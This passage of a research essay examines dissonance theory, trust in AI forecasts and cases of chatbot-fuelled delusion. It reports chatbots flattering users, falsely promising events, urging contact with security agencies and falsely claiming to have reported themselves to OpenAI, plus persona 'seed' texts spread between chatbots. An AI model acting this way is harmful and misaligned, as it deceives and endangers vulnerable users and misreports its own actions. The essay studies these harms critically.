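Dissonance theory also makes the more basic claim that people bring their beliefs into line with what they have done. Most laboratory work on it uses *induced compliance*, in which an experimenter gets people to write in favor of something they oppose. The theory predicts that those who felt free to refuse will relieve their discomfort by moving toward the position they argued for, because they have no excuse for having done it, whereas those who were simply told to write can blame the experimenter.

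*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment run in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. The researchers recruited 4,898 students and kept 3,822 for the main analysis. Those excluded included people who had guessed the purpose of the study or would not be at the university the following year. At nearly every site, the topic was a rise in tuition fees. One group had to write arguments for the rise. A second group was given the same task but reminded that they could choose whether to do it. A third group also had a free choice, but suggested other policies for the university to consider.

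Students who received the reminder felt much freer to decline, but it made no difference to their opinions. On a scale from 1 to 9, support for higher fees averaged 2.60 among students who had chosen to argue for them and 2.66 among those who had been told to. Students who wrote about other policies averaged 2.14. Writing against their own view therefore shifted students' attitudes by about half a point, although most still firmly opposed the rise.

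That half-point has more than one possible explanation. The students may have changed their minds to relieve the discomfort of being inconsistent, and they did report more discomfort and inner conflict when they argued against their own view. But among those with a free choice, the more uncomfortable students ended up less favourable to the fee rise, the opposite of what one would expect if they were relieving discomfort. The students may instead have persuaded themselves while thinking up arguments. Vaidis and colleagues could not rule this out, and they warn that they had not designed the study to test the role of emotion.

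Defenders of the theory replied that the two groups differed too little in how free they felt to refuse. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that students in the low-choice group rated this freedom at 4.44 out of 9, near the middle of the scale. If these students also felt free, they should have changed their attitudes as well, and the comparison would show no difference. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answered that nine earlier studies had reported even higher ratings in their low-choice groups, yet researchers had counted those studies as support for the theory.

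Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, used the same data but grouped the students by how free they said they had felt, rather than by the instructions they had received. Among those who argued for higher fees, only those who reported a good deal of freedom had moved towards that position. This is what the theory predicts, but the comparison is no longer randomised. As Sleegers and colleagues note, students who hated the idea of higher fees may have felt more pressured by the task and also been harder to persuade. The original randomised comparison avoids this problem. If feeling free changes attitudes, the students who received the reminder should have shifted more than the others, but they did not, even though the reminder raised the sense of freedom by about two points out of nine.

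Another objection was that the students did a short unrelated task first, which might have made the essay seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues reply that people in daily life have almost always just been doing something else. If a short unrelated task is enough to prevent the effect, the effect can't explain much about how people behave outside a laboratory.

Vaidis and colleagues also reviewed 104 earlier studies of this kind. The average group had about 17 people, and none of the studies had registered an analysis plan in advance. The 1983 experiment they used as their model had ten people per group. With groups that small, a difference is statistically significant only if it is close to a full standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people's answers vary). The essay effect in the replication was about a quarter of that. An experiment with ten people per group would nearly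 always miss an effect of this size, and would greatly overestimate it when it did detect it. The many experiments that the Harmon-Joneses cite in support of dissonance theory are therefore weaker evidence than they sound, at least for this method.

The replication weakens one reason to expect lone users of an AI oracle to double down, which is that they usually choose for themselves to act on a prediction. It does not refute dissonance theory, as Sleegers and colleagues say, and it did not test contradicted beliefs about the world, since the students learned nothing new about tuition fees. The effect of writing may be more relevant to lone users. A user who writes an explanation of why the prediction has not really failed is arguing for one side, as the students did, and may end up slightly more convinced by those arguments.

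### Whether doubt makes people recruit

None of these experiments measured whether people proselytize more after a belief is contradicted. That is a separate claim from doubling down, because someone can hold on to a belief without promoting it, or promote it while full of doubt. Before 21 May, most of the Family Radio followers said they had spent a lot of time "spreading the word". The forum posts afterwards came from approved members who were mostly reassuring one another, so the posts can't show whether anyone tried harder to win over outsiders.

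Gal and Rucker (2010), in *When in Doubt, Shout!*, noted that no experiment had tested Festinger's claim about proselytizing, and tested it themselves by lowering people's confidence. In one experiment, volunteers wrote down their views on animal testing, some with their non-dominant hand, which tends to make people less sure of what they write. In the other two, volunteers recalled times they had felt uncertain. Volunteers could then argue for one of their own views, for example about what to eat or which kind of computer to buy. In all three experiments, people whose confidence had been lowered put more effort into persuading others or said they were more willing to try.

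The effect was stronger for beliefs that mattered to the person, and it depended on whether the listener seemed open-minded. It was weaker among people who had first been able to affirm their beliefs. This fits Hardyck and Braden's suggestion that the Pentecostals in the shelters reassured one another well enough that they didn't need converts.

The experiments had only around a hundred people each, so they share some of the weakness of the older dissonance studies. They also didn't test what happens when a prediction fails. Remembering a time of uncertainty isn't evidence against vegetarianism in the way that a flood failing to come is evidence against the person who predicted it. And the volunteers wrote their messages because an experimenter asked them to, so even writing a longer one is very different from telephoning newspapers or knocking on doors.

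Even so, the result suggests that proselytizing after a failure, if it occurs, could be a sign of weakened confidence. On Festinger's account, believers recruit to restore a conviction they are determined to keep. In Gal and Rucker's experiments, the people who argued hardest were those whose confidence had just dropped. A person who urges friends to try a chatbot the day after it got something badly wrong may therefore be less sure of it than before, even if the enthusiasm looks like stronger belief.

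The finding about affirmation also suggests how a chatbot might affect recruiting. If it reassures users right after a failed prediction, they may keep their belief but feel less need to convince others. If it admits the error, they may feel the kind of doubt that made Gal and Rucker's volunteers argue harder, though users who fully accept the admission would have no reason to argue. To test this, an experimenter would have to let a prediction fail for some believers and come true for others, then measure separately how much they trust the source and how many people they try to win over.

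## Experiments on people who watch AI predictions succeed and fail

Several research teams have run part of that experiment with AI. They let people watch an AI system succeed or fail, then measured how much they relied on it afterward. None measured proselytizing, so their results can't show whether a failure leads to it.

### Belief before anyone knows the outcome

How much trust people can lose depends on how much they start with. *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) measured the initial trust of 238 paid volunteers. The volunteers gave their time and place of birth, took a short personality test and played an investment game with $10,000 of pretend money. The researchers had told them to expect three personalised predictions about their future investing, one from astrology, one from their personality and one from an AI model. In fact, the predictions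 were prewritten. Half the volunteers, chosen at random, read that they were rational investors who would earn above-average returns, while the rest read that they were impulsive and would do worse than average.

Volunteers rated each prediction from 1 to 7 for validity (whether it was convincing and accurate), usefulness and how well it described them, and also rated the reliability of its source. In the researchers' statistical model, the favourable AI prediction scored 5.1 for validity, about the same as the personality prediction and 0.66 points higher than the astrological one. The unfavourable AI prediction scored about 1.2 points lower, just under the midpoint of the scale, so people were roughly neutral about it. They also rated the reliability of the source 0.9 points below the validity of the prediction, whereas Jensen's followers trusted him more than the dates he predicted.

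People with stronger paranormal beliefs gave the AI prediction higher ratings. The volunteers' scores on the paranormal scale ranged from 15 to 95, and a score 20 points higher went with about 0.4 points more belief in the prediction. The scale also included questions about God, heaven and the soul, so it measured ordinary religious belief as well as superstition. People who liked AI or were curious about their own investing believed the prediction more, while older and more conscientious people believed it less. A taste for analytical thinking, familiarity with AI and self-reported gullibility had no clear relationship with belief.

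People who believed the astrological prediction also tended to believe the AI one. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence of "rational superstition", meaning that people trust AI more through intuition than through critical judgement. But the three texts made almost the same claim about the reader. Someone who sees herself as a level-headed investor will agree with a text that says she is one, whatever its supposed source, so her ratings will match even if she trusts neither astrology nor AI.

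No volunteer found out whether a prediction came true, so the experiment measured initial belief and not the response to failure.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on how people respond when a machine's forecasts fail. Its five studies, which predate chatbots, had between 206 and 1,036 participants each. In one, participants played university admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Some participants first watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the true results, some made 15 predictions themselves, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's next ten forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

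The model was more accurate than the participants in all five studies. Yet people who had watched it make predictions were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't, and in most of the studies this included those who had seen it beat the human forecaster. Seeing a human's errors did not make people significantly less likely to bet on the human. Dietvorst and colleagues named the reluctance to bet on the model *algorithm aversion* and concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

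Participants reasonably lost some confidence in the model, because the researchers had described it as a sophisticated tool built by thoughtful analysts, and its forecasts were off by about 23 percentile points on average. Their mistake was abandoning it for forecasts that were off by nearly 27. In another task, ranking US states by airline passengers, the model's errors were about half as large as the participants', yet watching it perform still made people less willing to use it.

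Other researchers have found *algorithm appreciation*. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), summarizing earlier research, reports that people sometimes follow identical advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than from a person. The two findings are compatible if people expect a lot of an algorithm until they see it fail. Dietvorst's data fit this explanation, since participants who had not watched the model were more confident in it than in the human.

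According to the same summary, experts in a subject tend to show more algorithm aversion. Experts can fall back on their own judgement, but users who consult an AI oracle because they have no idea what will happen cannot, so they may be slower to abandon it.

### How people read a record of hits and misses

In Dietvorst's studies the model and the humans made different errors, which makes it harder to tell how much the source mattered. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, avoided this problem by showing 900 people the same 24 records, each a sequence of eight successes and failures. They told one group that the records came from AI models (ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot) predicting whether a share price would rise or fall. A second group believed the predictions came from human forecasters, and a third believed the records came from dice rolls. After each record,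 participants decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success.

People paid attention to the success rate. The researchers compared each mostly successful record with its mirror image, in which every success became a failure. The successful version raised the share of people who counted on the next outcome by 56 percentage points for AI, 61 for human forecasters and 30 for dice. The difference between AI and humans was not significant in a simple test, but in a more detailed model people reacted slightly more strongly to humans. After a mostly failed record, people were a little less willing to count on a human than on an AI, which is the opposite of algorithm aversion.

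The order of successes and failures mattered much less. After a run of successes, people who thought they were watching dice expected a failure, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. For AI and human forecasters, order had almost no effect on average, so five misses in a row at the end of a record did hardly more damage than five at the start. Ignoring order is sensible if the forecaster's skill stays the same. It could be a mistake with a chatbot, because a company can replace the underlying model overnight, and recent results are then better evidence about the current model than older ones.

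A record of eight predictions is also weak evidence of skill. Someone guessing by coin flip would get at least six out of eight right about one time in seven. The participants may have known this and still counted on the next success, since that only required them to think it more likely than not.

Participants next learned how many of their own 24 decisions had been correct, and chose whether AI or a human would supply one last record. The researchers had selected among real outcomes so that the most common answers were mostly right for half the participants and mostly wrong for the rest.

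| Source in the first part | Chose the same source after good results | Chose the same source after bad results |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 65% | 47% |
| Human forecasters | 25% | 12% |

Bad results drove people away from AI and human forecasters to a similar degree, with no statistically significant difference. AI was still much more popular overall. But the score described the participants' guesses, not the forecaster's accuracy, so participants could have blamed themselves for bad results. They also had to choose either AI or a human, so the experiment measured whether people switched sources, not whether they would give up on forecasts.

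### Trust in language models after repeated errors

People also seem to react only mildly when they watch a generative AI tool fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans a tool that tried to draw ten diagrams and got one, three or five wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a prize of $0.50 for each success. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

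If people bid what the chance was worth to them, bids of $0.27 and $0.21 imply that they expected to succeed 54% and 42% of the time. Their expectations therefore fell by only 12 percentage points when the tool's success rate fell by 40, from 90% to 50%. They had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so their low bids may partly reflect doubts about their own skill. Errors on simple diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on complex ones, although the researchers had expected them to alarm people more.

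Trust can also change over several conversations. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many ended up agreeing with the model on the fifth question.

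| Student's view before the fifth conversation | Model's record on the first four questions | Agreed, if told the answers | Agreed, if not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | All right | 95% | 90% |
| Unsure | Half right | 80% | 88% |
| Unsure | All wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Sure, and correct | All right | 67% | 38% |
| Sure, and correct | All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Among students who never saw the correct answers, the model's record made no significant difference to how readily they followed it. Those who had talked to a model that was always wrong rated it as wrong more often than students with an accurate model rated theirs. People's stated views of an AI system's reliability can therefore be a poor predictor of whether they will act on its advice.

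Students who saw the answers responded to the model's record, but 61% of the unsure ones still sided with a model that had just been wrong four times in a row. By the earlier calculation, a user who starts out 90% sure that an oracle is reliable should be only about 1% sure after four misses. However, the students' agreement doesn't show that they trusted the model, because about 40% of the unsure students would have been expected to switch by chance, and the model's arguments may have persuaded some others whatever they thought of the model. When students were sure of a correct answer, only 21% gave it up for a model with a record of failure, which was not clearly more than chance.

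Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost through visible errors, and that successes do little to build it. In their third experiment, however, a visible run of successes did increase trust. Students who had seen that the model was right four times gave up a confident, correct answer for a false one 67% of the time, compared with 38% of those who had the same conversations but never saw the correct answers. People whose AI oracle has a good record may therefore be especially likely to believe it when it is wrong.

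In a fourth experiment, paid adults talked either to GPT-5 or to another participant who played the adviser. All of them saw the correct answers. Among those whose adviser was right half the time, GPT-5 persuaded 74% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 55% in the last, while human advisers persuaded 50% and then 45%. GPT-5's larger drop resembles algorithm aversion, but it may not reflect what people thought of AI. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of adviser they had. Of those who talked to GPT-5, 94% recognised it as an AI, but 53% of those with a human adviser also thought they were talking to an AI, and they were about as easy to persuade as the rest. The difference may have come from what the advisers wrote, since GPT-5's messages were about four times as long and relied much more on mathematics.

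Participants were also bad at working out why a model had been wrong. After talking to the model that was always wrong, which the researchers had instructed to mislead them, students rated honest error (5.7 out of 7) about as likely as deliberate deception (5.9). The distinction matters for a user deciding whether to rely on an oracle again, because honest errors may be confined to difficult subjects, while a deceptive system could mislead on any subject.

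Jones and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, people often learn late, or never, whether advice was right. A career decision may turn out badly for many reasons, and nobody can know how a relationship would have gone if the couple had stayed together. Few predictions fail as plainly as the one ChatGPT made to Micky Small, so users may keep trusting an AI oracle after many failures because they don't recognise them as failures.

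### Why a second model is a weak check

A user who doubts a chatbot's forecast may ask another chatbot, which helps only if the two tend to make different mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The error on each question was the probability the model gave the event, minus 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors always rose and fell together and 0 that they were unrelated. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

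Suppose two forecasters each get a share q of their confident yes-or-no forecasts wrong, and their mistakes have correlation ρ. The chance that both are wrong is then q² + ρq(1 − q). With q at 10%, the results are as follows.

| Correlation between mistakes | Chance that both are wrong | Chance that a forecast is wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 (typical of humans) | 2.8% | 3.3% |
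| 0.77 (Spiro's average for AI models) | 7.9% | 8.3% |

A user who asks one model faces a 10% risk of a wrong forecast. If a second model agrees, the risk falls only to 8.3%. If an equally accurate human agrees instead, it would typically fall to about 3%. The comparison is approximate because Spiro measured errors in probabilities, while the table treats each forecast as right or wrong.

A third model adds little. Spiro estimates that the three models together are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, and the standard formula, k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) for k forecasters, gives about 1.2. Asking the same model again in a new chat also adds little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and that a market of the ten copies was no more accurate than one copy alone.

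The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how far the models share the same flaws. If two models both give an event a 60% chance and it doesn't happen, their errors are identical even if neither reasoned badly. The models are also several generations old, and newer ones may differ more from one another. But if AI forecasters copy prediction-market prices, as Good Judgment suspects, that will make their errors alike too. Whatever the cause, two forecasts that go wrong together are a poor check on each other for a user who wants a second opinion.

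The models in Spiro's study also erred in the same direction, overestimating the chance that an event would happen by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A user who asks a second chatbot about something the first said would happen may therefore get an answer with the same bias. Spiro found no clear evidence that Metaculus forecasters had absorbed the models' errors since the launch of ChatGPT. But the test was too small to detect a modest effect, and skilled forecasters are among the people least likely to defer to a chatbot.

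Correlated errors also affect how many people are disappointed at once. Suppose 1,000 people ask various chatbots who will win an election, and each forecast has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, about 100 people will get a wrong answer at each election. If the chatbots always err together, all 1,000 will get a wrong answer at about one election in ten, and nobody will at the others. Predictions about soulmates would still fail one at a time, but a wrong forecast of a public event could disappoint users of several chatbots on the same day.

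Those users could find one another online, which would give them the social support that believers need, according to dissonance theory. They could also explain the failure away by arguing that every AI got it wrong, so nobody could have known. But models with similar errors often fail together even when an event was foreseeable, so their shared failure doesn't show that the event was unpredictable. The argument would be stronger if independent human forecasters had missed it too.

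### How far paid participants can stand in for believers

The participants in these experiments had very little to lose. Those in Herold's study earned £2.29 on average for about 14 minutes' work, those in Anthis's were bidding for 50 cents, and Jones's students took part for course credit. None had left a partner or given up a home because of a forecast. They had not chosen the AI system themselves, and they faced its errors without fellow believers. Their loss of trust is therefore not evidence against dissonance theory, and the same is true of the people who read corrections.

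The results are a better guide to casual users, who are probably the great majority. When these users see an AI system make a mistake, they tend to rely on it less, though often not by as much as the evidence warrants. The newer experiments show little sign that they judge mistakes by AI more harshly than mistakes by people.

It is unclear how higher stakes would change this, because a person who has risked a lot has more reason both to examine a failure carefully and to explain it away. The study of psychologists and failed replications doesn't settle the question, because a career interest in a finding is a much weaker commitment than that of Camping's followers.

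None of these teams recruited people because they relied heavily on AI, and none followed its participants for weeks or months. Anthis and colleagues found hints that errors on easy tasks mainly put off people who rarely or never follow news and other content about AI. If so, enthusiasts may already expect AI to fail at simple things and think little of it when it does. But the finding came from an exploratory analysis of a subgroup, so it needs to be tested in a new study.

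The experiments also left out much of what happens after a prediction fails in ordinary life. The researchers announced the correct answer, which participants had little reason to dispute. Participants then moved on to the next question without a conversation in which the AI could explain its mistake. A committed user has to judge for themselves whether a prediction has failed, and can ask the chatbot that made it.

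## Chatbot users whose promised events did not happen

When Micky Small's promised soulmate did not appear, she asked ChatGPT why. Within an hour she had an explanation, which kept her hoping for another four weeks. Hers is the best-documented case of a chatbot user facing a dated prediction that plainly failed. Most other known cases involve claims of a discovery or an awakened machine, which are harder for events to refute.

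### Micky Small's two appointments

Small had long used ChatGPT to work on screenplays. In spring 2025 it began telling her it had been with her through many lifetimes, according to NPR's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026). She already believed in past lives but found these claims absurd at first. She repeatedly asked whether they were real, and the chatbot always insisted they were. Soon she was talking to it for more than ten hours a day. It called itself Solara and told her a soulmate from 87 earlier lives would be waiting on a bench at a nature reserve in Carpinteria, just before sunset on 27 April.

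Part of the prediction failed before the date, when Small visited the reserve and found no bench. The chatbot said it had the place slightly wrong and moved the meeting to a beach a mile away. On the evening of the meeting, she asked from the beach whether the woman was really coming. "I am absolutely sure," it replied, in a transcript quoted in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*. The woman never came, and Small waited in the cold for half an hour after sunset before going back to her car.

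There she asked ChatGPT what had happened. It dropped the Solara persona and apologised, saying that if it had led her to expect something in real life, that was not true. Then it resumed the persona and said that the soulmate had not been ready and that Small was exactly where she was supposed to be. Over the next few weeks it also promised her a creative partner who would help her break into Hollywood, and it set a new meeting for 3:14 p.m. on 24 May at a Los Angeles bookstore. Nobody came, and when Small confronted the chatbot, it admitted that it had led her there twice.

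| Moment | Forecast | Source | Worldview |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bench at the reserve | Kept, with a new place | Kept | Kept |
| Nobody at the beach | Date dropped, soulmate kept | Shaken, then kept | Kept |
| Nobody at the bookstore | Dropped | Dropped as a guide to her future | Kept |
| Early 2026 | Dropped | Uses chatbots as assistants only | Still believes in past lives |

Her trip to the bookstore may have been doubling down, but a person with much weaker belief might also have gone. If her trust had fallen from 90% to 64%, as in the earlier calculation, a 90-minute drive would still have been worthwhile for a chance of meeting her soulmate. Neither news report gives her level of confidence before each date.

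The case fits the idea of a demand for beliefs quite well. Small says she wanted a happy ending, and after the first failure the chatbot promised her a career as well as a wife. Its support may also have helped her keep believing for a while, as fellow believers do in dissonance theory. At the bookstore it again assured her that the soulmate was coming, but this time she stopped believing. She told CBS News that her spiral ended as she waited there, so the chatbot's later confession probably confirmed what she had already concluded.

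No one can know whether she would have stopped in April if the chatbot had kept to its apology. Neither report describes her trying to convert anyone between the two dates. Afterwards she reread her conversations to find out how they had gone wrong, and began moderating a forum for people with similar experiences. She still finds chatbots useful, but forces them back into what she calls "assistant mode" when she feels drawn in.

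### Allan Brooks and the timing of his outreach

Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, believed for nearly three weeks that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. The New York Times publicized his story in August 2025, and *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) follows it almost day by day. On 6 May 2025, Brooks asked ChatGPT about the number pi and suggested that numbers might change over time. ChatGPT praised the idea lavishly, named the theory "chronoarithmics" and soon told him that the theory could break the encryption protecting banks and governments. Brooks, who had not finished high school, repeatedly asked whether he was deluded, and the chatbot always said no.

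On 15 May, at ChatGPT's urging, Brooks wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and other bodies, and messaged cryptographers on LinkedIn. One expert replied two days later with puzzles to solve and then stopped answering. ChatGPT told Brooks that at least one security agency was probably watching him. Later in May, the chatbot claimed to have decoded a message from space, and he contacted a well-known astronomer and dozens of junior researchers but got no replies.

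That silence began to weaken his certainty, according to NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). One unanswered message should hardly matter, because busy experts ignore strangers whether or not the strangers are right, but many unanswered messages can be strong evidence. Suppose an expert would ignore a real discovery 80% of the time and a false one 98% of the time. If twenty experts independently ignored the message, the odds that the discovery was real would fall by a factor of about 58. Brooks seems to have reasoned similarly. He could understand a famous astronomer ignoring him, but not all the junior researchers as well.

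On 24 May Brooks consulted Google's chatbot, Gemini. He had done this once before, and Gemini had said that if his theory were viable, he would be a modern Einstein. It had not said whether the theory was viable, but ChatGPT enthusiastically agreed with the reply, and Brooks felt briefly reassured. This time he described the discovery as a hypothetical and asked for the odds that it was wrong. Gemini said the chance that it was real was close to zero. For half an hour he passed each chatbot's arguments to the other, until ChatGPT conceded that it had made everything up.

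ChatGPT then told Brooks that it had reported itself to OpenAI staff, which it could not do. Brooks also complained to the company himself, so he was no longer relying only on the chatbot's word.

All of Brooks's attempts to spread the theory came before he accepted that it was false. The chatbot prompted the second round, which promoted a new claim, the message from space. A defender of Festinger could still call that round recruiting after a setback, since it followed the silence that met the first. After 24 May, Brooks contacted strangers to warn them about chatbots. He posted his story in online AI communities, helped to found a support group, and left his job at the end of 2025 to work for it. He was now arguing against his former belief, but someone who only counted his messages before and after the disconfirmation could mistake this for proselytizing.

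### Other discoveries and what ended them

NPR, CBS News and Milton describe four more people who believed that they had made a discovery or awakened a machine.

| Person | Belief | What they did about it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| James, New York State | ChatGPT was alive and needed rescuing | Secretly spent $900 on a computer to free it | An article about Brooks |
| Chad Nicholls, Ohio | He had found a new way to train AI | Spent six months on a therapy chatbot | A television report about Brooks |
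| Joe Alary, Toronto | He was close to a unified theory of physics | Spent over $25,000 and hired programmers | The programmers found nothing usable |
| Tom Millar, Sudbury | He was a visionary physicist | Applied to be pope | His wife left him |

Nicholls had plenty of contrary evidence before he saw the television report. His therapy chatbot failed whenever he tested it, but each time he asked ChatGPT whether the project was real, it said yes. An engineer could reasonably have blamed one failure on a bug. But after months of failures, ChatGPT's assurances were very little evidence that the project was real, because it gave the same answer however the tests turned out.

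News about a stranger can weaken a belief that survived failed tests, because it changes how strongly the chatbot's claims support that belief. Suppose someone initially gives a 10% chance that their chatbot has become conscious, and thinks that a conscious chatbot would certainly say so but an ordinary one would say so only once in 100 times. When the chatbot makes the claim, their estimate should rise to 92%. If they then learn that ordinary chatbots make this claim to half of the people who have such conversations, it should fall to 18%. James recognised his own experience within a few paragraphs of the article and saw how little his chatbot's claims proved, although he had learned nothing new about the chatbot itself.

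These cases also show why recruiting depends on what people believe. Brooks thought he had to warn the authorities, while James kept quiet because he feared OpenAI would shut the chatbot down. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine people with similar experiences and found that some had publicised their work, contacted outsiders or pursued patents. The chatbot's encouragement is enough to explain these efforts, as it is for Brooks's, without any failed prediction.

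### Support groups for former believers

The Human Line, a group Brooks helped found, had about 200 members when NPR reported on it. It began as a Reddit chat and moved to Discord, where members talk in text channels and weekly calls. Some members have given up a delusional belief, and others are relatives of people who may still hold one. Small, James and Nicholls also moderate its discussions.

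According to dissonance theory, social support helps people keep a belief. The Human Line offers support to people who have given one up, which may help them avoid returning to it. After months with a chatbot that never contradicted him, James values the disagreement and slower replies he gets there. People who leave a prophetic group often lose their friends in it, but a lone chatbot user may gain a community by giving up the belief.

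Users who stop believing a chatbot often do not leave it completely. Dex, a co-founder, told NPR that the hardest members to deal with are those who have recently stopped believing but still speak of their own chatbot with reverence. Many of Jensen's followers similarly gave up his claims but kept some attachment to him when his predicted dates failed. Others keep using chatbots for practical reasons. The poster *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) quotes a participant who refused to give up chatbots because they made work "too productive".

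*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) quotes a message in which one user excused the chatbot. The user reasoned that if the chatbot had lied, it had not known it was lying, and that a true friend would not leave after one fight. The user accepted that the claim was false but defended the relationship, which a failed forecast can't refute.

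### Groups around awakened chatbots

Spiralism is a loose set of beliefs about AI consciousness, named after the spirals that chatbots kept bringing up when discussing it. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) describes reading hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts to trace how it spread. From April 2025, users, mostly of GPT-4o, began to report that their chatbots had "awakened". Many then posted manifestos on their chatbots' behalf, formed pairs with them called "dyads", and set up forums and websites to promote the spiral.

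Recruiting was part of spiralism almost from the start. According to The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into*, believers publish texts, written with a chatbot, that bring out the same personality when pasted into another chatbot. Lopez calls these texts "seeds" and found that about half of those tested worked. When a seed works, a newcomer who has heard that it will awaken a chatbot sees the promised personality appear. But the text describes or evokes that personality, so its appearance is not evidence that the chatbot is conscious.

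Spiralists do not seem to share any forecast specific enough to fail. Lopez reports talk of unity, self-awareness, endless growth and sometimes a successor to present civilisation, but no common date, and doubts that they share one coherent ideology. *Social (Cult)ure* (2026), an opinion column in the student newspaper The Link, describes Robotheism, a similar movement which teaches that an "Eternal Code" underlies creation and that followers have awakened a dormant God in their chatbots. It mentions no dated event either. Without a dated prediction, these groups can't face the kind of public failure that Martin's or Jensen's followers did.

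Morgan Sung, who hosts the KQED programme on AI and religion, says chatbot users' spiritual delusions tend to take one of three forms. Users believe that they have reached enlightenment, that they are a messiah, or that they alone know of a coming apocalypse. Only the apocalypse is an event in the outside world, and the chatbot may not give a date for it.

Such beliefs are not always a sign of illness, although the column in The Link treats them that way. *From chatbots to astral intelligences* describes people with spiritual beliefs about AI who show no paranoia or delusions. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) treats the spiral communities as part of a broader shift, in which implausible claims become easier to entertain and AI systems gain authority. Clinical delusions may be only the most severe form of this shift.

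Groups that make no dated predictions can still face a crisis when a company changes or withdraws their model. Milton reports that members of a forum for people with AI partners held virtual funerals for the partners before GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's main model in August 2025. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. Some users had organised to save it in a movement called Keep4o, which *The alignment problem is upstream of the model* mentions. These people were attached to the model but were not necessarily spiralists.

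Believers had also prepared for the loss of a model. Lopez found that they shared guides to making "spores", files that describe a persona so that it can reappear elsewhere, and often moved personas to other companies' models. Moore and colleagues saw users perform rituals and send coded messages to preserve "their" chatbot and check that it was still the same one.

For such a believer, the retirement of a model resembles a prophet's death more than a failed prediction of a date. It refutes the belief only if the chatbot had promised to survive on that model. A user who pastes the old description into a new model and gets a familiar reply can conclude that the persona has moved, much as Southcott's followers concluded that Shiloh had gone to heaven. Unlike them, the user can talk to the supposed survivor. If the new model answers in a flatter tone, the user might decide that the company has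 imprisoned the persona, or that it was never there. Nobody seems to have measured how often spiralists reached each conclusion after February 2026.

### How common deference and delusion are in chat logs

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the 2026 studies of chat logs, used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. With hundreds of millions of people using chatbots, even this rate implies a large number of such conversations.

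The study also found extreme deference. Some users called the chatbot "Master" or "guru", asked its permission for everyday decisions and told it that it knew better than they did. Others had it write their romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them and estimates of the chance of success. They often sent the text unchanged and came straight back for the next instruction. Some later regretted messages they had sent and wished they had trusted their intuition, which is a modest update after bad advice.

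Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm, but they gave these ratings too early to know whether the advice worked out. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, so they could not link a complaint about a failed prediction to the original forecast if the user made it in a later conversation.

OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which NPR converts to about 560,000 people. This figure is not comparable with the Claude result, which counts conversations with a risk of false belief rather than people with possible signs of illness. Neither figure shows how many people had received a prediction.

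Moore and colleagues studied far fewer people in much more detail. They collected 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 users who reported psychological harm, and had an AI model label each message. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. These rates describe people selected because they had reported harm, not chatbot users in general. The labels are also rough. Human raters who checked a sample of the messages the model had flagged rejected about a third of the labels.

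Only two of the 19 users felt a need to report their discoveries to authorities such as scientific institutions or the media. One of them believed he or she had found a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another user tried to found a church. Outreach therefore seems far from universal even in severe cases, though chat logs would not show anything users did without mentioning it to the chatbot.

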